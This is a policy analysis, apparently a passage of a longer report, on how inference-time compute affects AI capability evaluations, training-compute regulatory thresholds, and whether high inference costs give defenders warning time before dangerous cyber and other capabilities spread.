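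Published test results vary in how much detail they give about the number of attempts allowed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what developers had disclosed as of July 2025. In the most detailed entry, a model passed a cybersecurity challenge if any of 12 attempts succeeded, often had only one attempt at self-improvement tasks, and answered multiple-choice questions on biological risks by the consensus of 32 answers. Another entry mentioned five attempts at questions in a virology test, and the rest gave no such details or reported no tests. Even 12 attempts can be too few. A model with a 1.7% success rate, as in Irregular's cryptography challenge, would fail all 12 about 81% of the time.

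Costs generally go unreported, but Irregular names two exceptions. Anthropic's system card (a longer form of model card) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the average cost per attempt and per successful attempt on one cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI's update to its GPT-5.2 system card gives the cost per success on Irregular's own challenges. AISI wants testers to routinely publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it lacks the capability or because its budget was too small.

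Monitoring after release can catch some of what a limited test misses. Goemans and colleagues say the EU's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires it. They also suggest that developers follow public benchmarks and online forums, and retest a released model when someone finds a new way to improve its performance.

### Why training-compute thresholds miss this

Before deciding how large a test budget to require, regulators have to decide which models need testing. Many set a threshold for the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The EU AI Act's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶.

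*The Inference Gap*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that a developer can train a model below the threshold, then use test-time compute to raise its performance to the level of models above it. The paper's wider claim that existing frameworks fail to address test-time compute is too strong, since Google's framework mentions it explicitly, but the claim does hold for a threshold based only on training.

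Toby Ord put numbers on the problem in the Forethought paper, using the rule of thumb that counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of one in pre-training. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and give it 10,000 times the usual inference, which is four tenfold increases:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP (which Ord rounds to 10²⁷), or about 60 times the EU threshold. A user might be able to afford this for only a few tasks, but those could be enough to do harm.

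Ord's own main reservation was that many methods stop helping well before 10,000 times the usual compute, so most of it might be wasted on a model as old as GPT-4. But Ord noted that developers were quickly raising this limit, and that o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) checked the argument against benchmark data. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as part of a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For the best models released in each half-year, performance levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens, though that number has generally grown over time. Models with more training also scored higher at every inference budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that test-time compute weakens training thresholds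 but leaves them usable.

The study estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 1.4 tenfold increases in inference, which is almost exactly Ord's rule stated in reverse. Its token counts imply a smaller increase. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or 1.16 tenfold increases, so inference was a somewhat better substitute for training compute on this exam than either Ord or Ruiloba Portilla suggests. The comparison also mixes models of different ages. Newer models tend to have both more training compute and better training methods, which could make training compute look more important than it is.

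A single exchange rate hides large differences between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on a test of customer-service agents. Larger models tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring if dangerous tasks are mostly hard.

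Adding inference to the legal threshold would be awkward, because a regulator can measure a model's training compute once, but each user chooses how much inference to buy. Ord says the present rules are meant to regulate dangerous objects, while a rule that covers inference would have to regulate dangerous uses of them. A developer's own policy can avoid this problem. OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for complying with the law, that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

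One possible fix Ord suggested is to keep the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose later training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference compute. Nearly all leading models now receive such training, so in practice the lower threshold would become the main one.

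## Whether high costs give warning time

Missing a dangerous capability in a test would matter less if every such capability started out too expensive to do much harm. Governments and companies could watch what the best-funded systems do, and prepare before everyone can afford the same. Warning time is the interval between the first visible demonstration of a capability and the moment when someone can use it in a way that matters. The argument that high prices provide it has five premises:

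1. A new capability is expensive at first.
2. Someone demonstrates it where others can see it.
3. Serious harm or upheaval requires cheap or widespread use.
4. The price falls slowly enough to leave time to prepare.
5. People use that time.

### The first human-level systems

Toby Ord's Forethought paper of February 2025 made a version of this argument about the first "human-level" AI systems. If developers had kept improving AI mainly through larger training runs, those systems might have cost much less to run than people cost to employ. Their owner could have put them to work at once, made a large profit, and used it to rent more chips to run more copies. Heavy use of inference weakens this loop, because each tenfold increase in inference can make the system up to ten times as expensive to use. For a while, the systems might even cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers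 could then study the systems and show them to world leaders before the systems transformed society.

AI is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so there may be no single moment when it becomes human-level. Ord suggests looking at one job at a time and asking whether the first system to do it better than a person will cost more or less than that person's wages.

Ord also expected fewer copies to run at once. A developer can run a model on the chips used to train it, and Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that those chips could run millions of copies. If the model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so 2 million copies become 20,000. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a revised version of the paper, Ord (2025) adds that it may be more accurate to think of the copies as slower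 rather than fewer. Amodei had put AI at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a hundredfold slowdown would leave it between a tenth of human speed and human speed.

New chips would gradually make up for this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents was growing 4.6-fold a year, a rate at which it would grow 100-fold in three years. OpenAI might need slightly longer, about 3.3 years, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. More efficient models would shorten the wait. If the computing needed for each task also fell by two-thirds each year, which is close to the rough estimate of technical progress by Gundlach and colleagues, 4.6-fold growth in capacity would make up the difference in about 21 months.

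Even the reduced number of copies could matter a lot, depending on what they do. Twenty thousand copies working in customer service would hardly affect the world's labour market, but 20,000 copies capable of AI research would probably outnumber the human researchers at any AI company.

### Capabilities that start out cheap

High costs give warning time only if a capability is expensive at first, and some are not. Redwood Research found that frontier models cost only about 3% as much as a person on METR's software tasks. If that ratio holds, the first system to do a job as well as a person could be cheaper than the person as soon as it goes on sale.

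GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations and GPT-6.2 Astra's solutions to AISI's hardest cyber range also cost little from the start. The conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős are the clearest exception. High initial prices seem most likely where a model rarely succeeds, because each success then requires paying for many failed attempts.

A capability can also be available cheaply before anyone notices it. When Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers thought smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download might already do much of what Mythos could. They based this partly on the AI security firm AISLE's work on several of the software flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. If they were right, the danger already existed when defenders learned of it from the expensive demonstration.

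### Capabilities that outsiders can't see

A high price keeps customers away, but the developer can still use the model internally. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference per day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges developers. Researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 per day, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days. In total, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Epoch AI found in October that this inference spending had recently been doubling roughly every month.

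The median was about $150 a day in early July and then climbed steeply. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers were using the model intensively for more than a month before the public could.

Agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But outsiders know all this only because OpenAI chose to publish it. OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to report their progress towards self-improving AI.

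Ord worried about this kind of use. A developer can spend heavily on inference as part of training, and the EU AI Act requires oversight only once the developer puts the resulting model on the EU market. The developer's best models could improve a great deal without anyone outside knowing. Policymakers couldn't try the models themselves, so they would be slower to regulate, and the eventual release would be more of a shock. Ord therefore recommended that companies disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans for improving them.

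Using an expensive model in training can also make its abilities cheap. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind described in 2017. DeepMind repeated three steps:

1. Let the current network guide a search through thousands of possible moves and replies. The search plays much better than the network does alone, but uses far more computing.
2. Train the network to predict the moves that the search prefers and the eventual winner, so that it plays better without searching.
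3. Use the improved network to guide the next round of searches.

After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the world's best human players. Without search, the network alone reached 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. DeepMind had used an enormous amount of inference during training, but the trained network could choose a professional-strength move in a single pass.

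Language models might improve in the same way. A developer would run a model at great expense on hard problems, train a new model to give the same answers with less reasoning, and repeat. Unlike Go, most useful work has no exact winner and loser. Ord noted in the October 2025 revision that no AI company had yet visibly made this work for language models, and he counted that against the idea. But a single round of distillation is already common, and it weakens the case for warning time. If the developer runs the expensive model only in private, the public may first see the capability in a cheap product.

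Rival companies may also distill a model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that US officials alleged Chinese developers had used American models to build comparable systems at lower cost. The allegations were unproven when Axios reported them in July.

A capability can go unnoticed because nobody has paid for the tests that would reveal it. Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the model's time horizon was 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Anyone relying on the two-million-token test would have started preparing late.

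### When one success is enough

Ord's economic argument concerns systems that change society through millions of uses, but some harms require only a single use. A state that can spend more than $10 million on one task, as Noam Brown suggested, doesn't have to wait for the price to fall.

Ord acknowledged this in the revised paper. A thief who steals a model's weights still has to pay for inference, which makes theft less attractive to someone who wants to run the model at scale. But a person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need excellent performance on only a few tasks. Because extra inference can make up for a weaker model, more models become good enough for that person's purposes.

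One expensive success can also harm many people at little extra cost. The source code of the web browser Firefox is public, so when its programmers fix a security flaw, an attacker can read the fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 result from the organisation's researchers. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who used one of these attacks against 10,000 people would have spent ten cents per victim on AI.

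Discoveries in cryptography have the same property. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos had found on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by a cryptography researcher, explains that the attack roughly halves HAWK's bits of security and that working code breaks a deliberately weakened version in a few hours. The post's passing remark about not having "Mythos and $100k to spend" hints at the cost of such work but is not a real estimate. Whatever Anthropic spent, anyone with the code can now repeat the attack on the weakened version for the price of a few hours' computing.

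Nobody had to hurry to replace HAWK, because it was only a candidate for a future standard. In this case a costly model gave ample warning, but that depended on who found the weakness first and on HAWK not yet being in use.

### A capability that costs $10 million

Suppose an AI system can do some dangerous task for $10 million, and the price then falls 13-fold a year, the newest estimate for a fixed level of performance. The table applies the delay formula from the section on falling prices. The last column uses the pattern Roodman and Bye found, in which the price decline slows over time.

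| Who could buy it | Budget | Wait at a steady 13 times a year | Wait if the decline slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | $10 million | None | None |
| A large company | $1 million | 11 months | 7 months |
| A well-funded gang | $100,000 | 22 months | 17 months |
| A small group | $10,000 | 32 months | 33 months |
| A tester with a small budget | $100 | 54 months | 69 months |

The state can buy the capability immediately, so the high price gives its targets no warning. If the first success is public, everyone else has 32 months to prepare before the small group can afford the capability. If it is secret, and testers wait until the task fits their usual $100 budget, they discover the capability about four and a half years after the first success and nearly two years after the small group could first afford it. Testers can avoid this delay by spending more or by projecting from cheaper runs,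 with the difficulties described in the previous section.

A projection this long could easily be wrong. Reasoning models have been on sale only since September 2024, a shorter period than the small group's projected 32-month wait. The rate at which costs fall also varies widely between tasks. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. The small group would wait 26 months at the first rate and nearly six years at the second.

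Competition can cut prices abruptly. AISI compared the cost of cybersecurity tasks that two models both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. If costs fell at a steady 13-fold a year, this 45-fold drop would take about 18 months. Tasks that both models always solve are the easier ones, so the comparison is probably weak evidence about capabilities at the frontier.

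The price could also rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them. In a shortage, a state could outbid other customers, and everyone without much money would wait longer. And as Denain argued, models below some minimum size may never be capable agents, in which case the price would stop falling before it reached $100.

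Knowing that a task is possible may lower its price more than cheaper tokens do. If most of the $10 million went on failed attempts, as most of the money did in FrontierMath Erdős, someone who learns which approach worked can skip those attempts. A public demonstration therefore warns defenders but may also help imitators, especially if it includes details of the method.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

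Anyone can download an open-weight model. After its release, nobody can withdraw it or monitor everyone who uses it, and users can often remove its safeguards. AISI describes the time before open-weight models match the best closed ones as "preparation time" for defenders.

In the latest estimate for cybersecurity, from October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI's July estimate was a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, and AISI tested an older version, GLM-5.2, so the October figure doesn't mean that the lag has started growing again. The lag is shorter on general capability, where Epoch AI put the average at four months since January 2026.

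When progress is fast, a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI also cautioned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding flaws.

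All these estimates start from around the date a closed model became public. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies very probably have much better models internally and take months to release them, while Chinese companies use those months to keep improving theirs. If an American company holds a model for three months and an open-weight model matches it six months after release, the real lag is nine months. Outsiders get the extra three months of warning only if the company announces what the model can do before releasing it.

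Ord expected high inference costs to make open-weight models both less useful and less dangerous, since users would have to pay those costs themselves. So far, open-weight models have been cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

The six-to-seven-month lag doesn't replace the 32 months in the example, because the two measure different things. AISI's main comparison allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so the lag shows how soon an open-weight model can match a closed one on a modest budget. A capability that still costs $10 million on a closed model would probably remain very expensive on an open-weight model that caught up six months later. For capabilities that are already cheap on closed models, such as finding many kinds of software flaw, the lag is the better estimate of how long defenders have.

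### Warning from withholding a model

Defenders can also gain time when a developer restricts who can use a capability. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would at first limit GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Z.ai also restricted GLM-5.3 at first, giving only selected security partners access in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Restricting access has an advantage over a high price because the developer can choose to let defenders in first, whereas a rich attacker can pay any price that a rich defender can.

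The most important recent example came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them over the preceding months while testing unreleased models. Both companies promptly told the US government, which on December 2 called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that rely on different mathematics. The companies say that the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

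The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also didn't say how much the work cost. Defenders have time to respond because the companies kept the findings secret and did not release the models, and this would be true however much the discoveries had cost.

Anyone can follow published prices and estimate roughly when a capability will become affordable, but a secret can end without notice if someone leaks it, steals it or makes the same discovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which makes it more likely that a third could. The joint statement notes that American labs are not the only ones doing research.

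### Whether people use the time

Warning time helps only if people respond faster than the danger spreads. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but have brought this forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving earlier. Few organisations have as much money or expertise, so many others will probably take longer.

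Some damage may also be impossible to prevent with any response. If the weaknesses affect message encryption, an attacker who has already recorded encrypted traffic could read it once they work out the method, even if the sender has switched to a safer system by then.

Developers can act on early evidence of dangerous capabilities within days, though the effect may be narrower than it looks. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra after preliminary signs that the model had critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, computing allocated to models of that class fell by 59% over the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of the fall by shifting computing to other models.

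There is a little evidence that defenders have kept up so far. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident, even though more capable hacking models had become available. Three months is a short period, and a poll of individuals would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

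### Which harms a high price delays

The argument for warning time is strongest for the mass replacement of workers. To take over an occupation, AI has to complete millions of tasks for less than people charge, so a high price per task or a shortage of chips would hold it back. Employers and governments could watch the price fall towards wages. But the argument assumes that AI is at first more expensive than people, and METR's data suggest this may never be true for many kinds of software work. In those cases, the limited number of AI copies and the time companies need to reorganise their work would delay replacement more than price would.

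Crimes against large numbers of people come next, because criminals need to make a profit on each victim. If an AI attack costs $1,000 per victim and brings in $200, nobody will use it widely until the price has fallen fivefold. If prices fall 13-fold a year, that takes seven or eight months. High costs don't give this protection if one attack works on everybody, as the Firefox attacks could have worked on anyone who hadn't yet received the update.

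A high price limits how many attackers can use AI for espionage, sabotage and weapons, but it doesn't stop the richest. The limit is still valuable because a few states are easier to watch and deter than thousands of small groups, and a group with $10,000 may have to wait years for the price to fall. But the states that can afford it immediately are also the best able to carry out a complicated attack, so the most serious attacks could come first.

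High inference costs give very little warning of a discovery that can be reused, such as a new method for breaking a code, because once someone has paid to find it, others can copy it almost for free. How much warning people at risk get then depends mostly on who makes the discovery and whether they tell them.

The argument that high costs give warning time is weakest for AI that speeds up AI research. The people who would benefit most from such a system already own the chips, can run it in private, and would use it to build better and cheaper models. A cost of $10 million would not deter them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $10 million every two hours.
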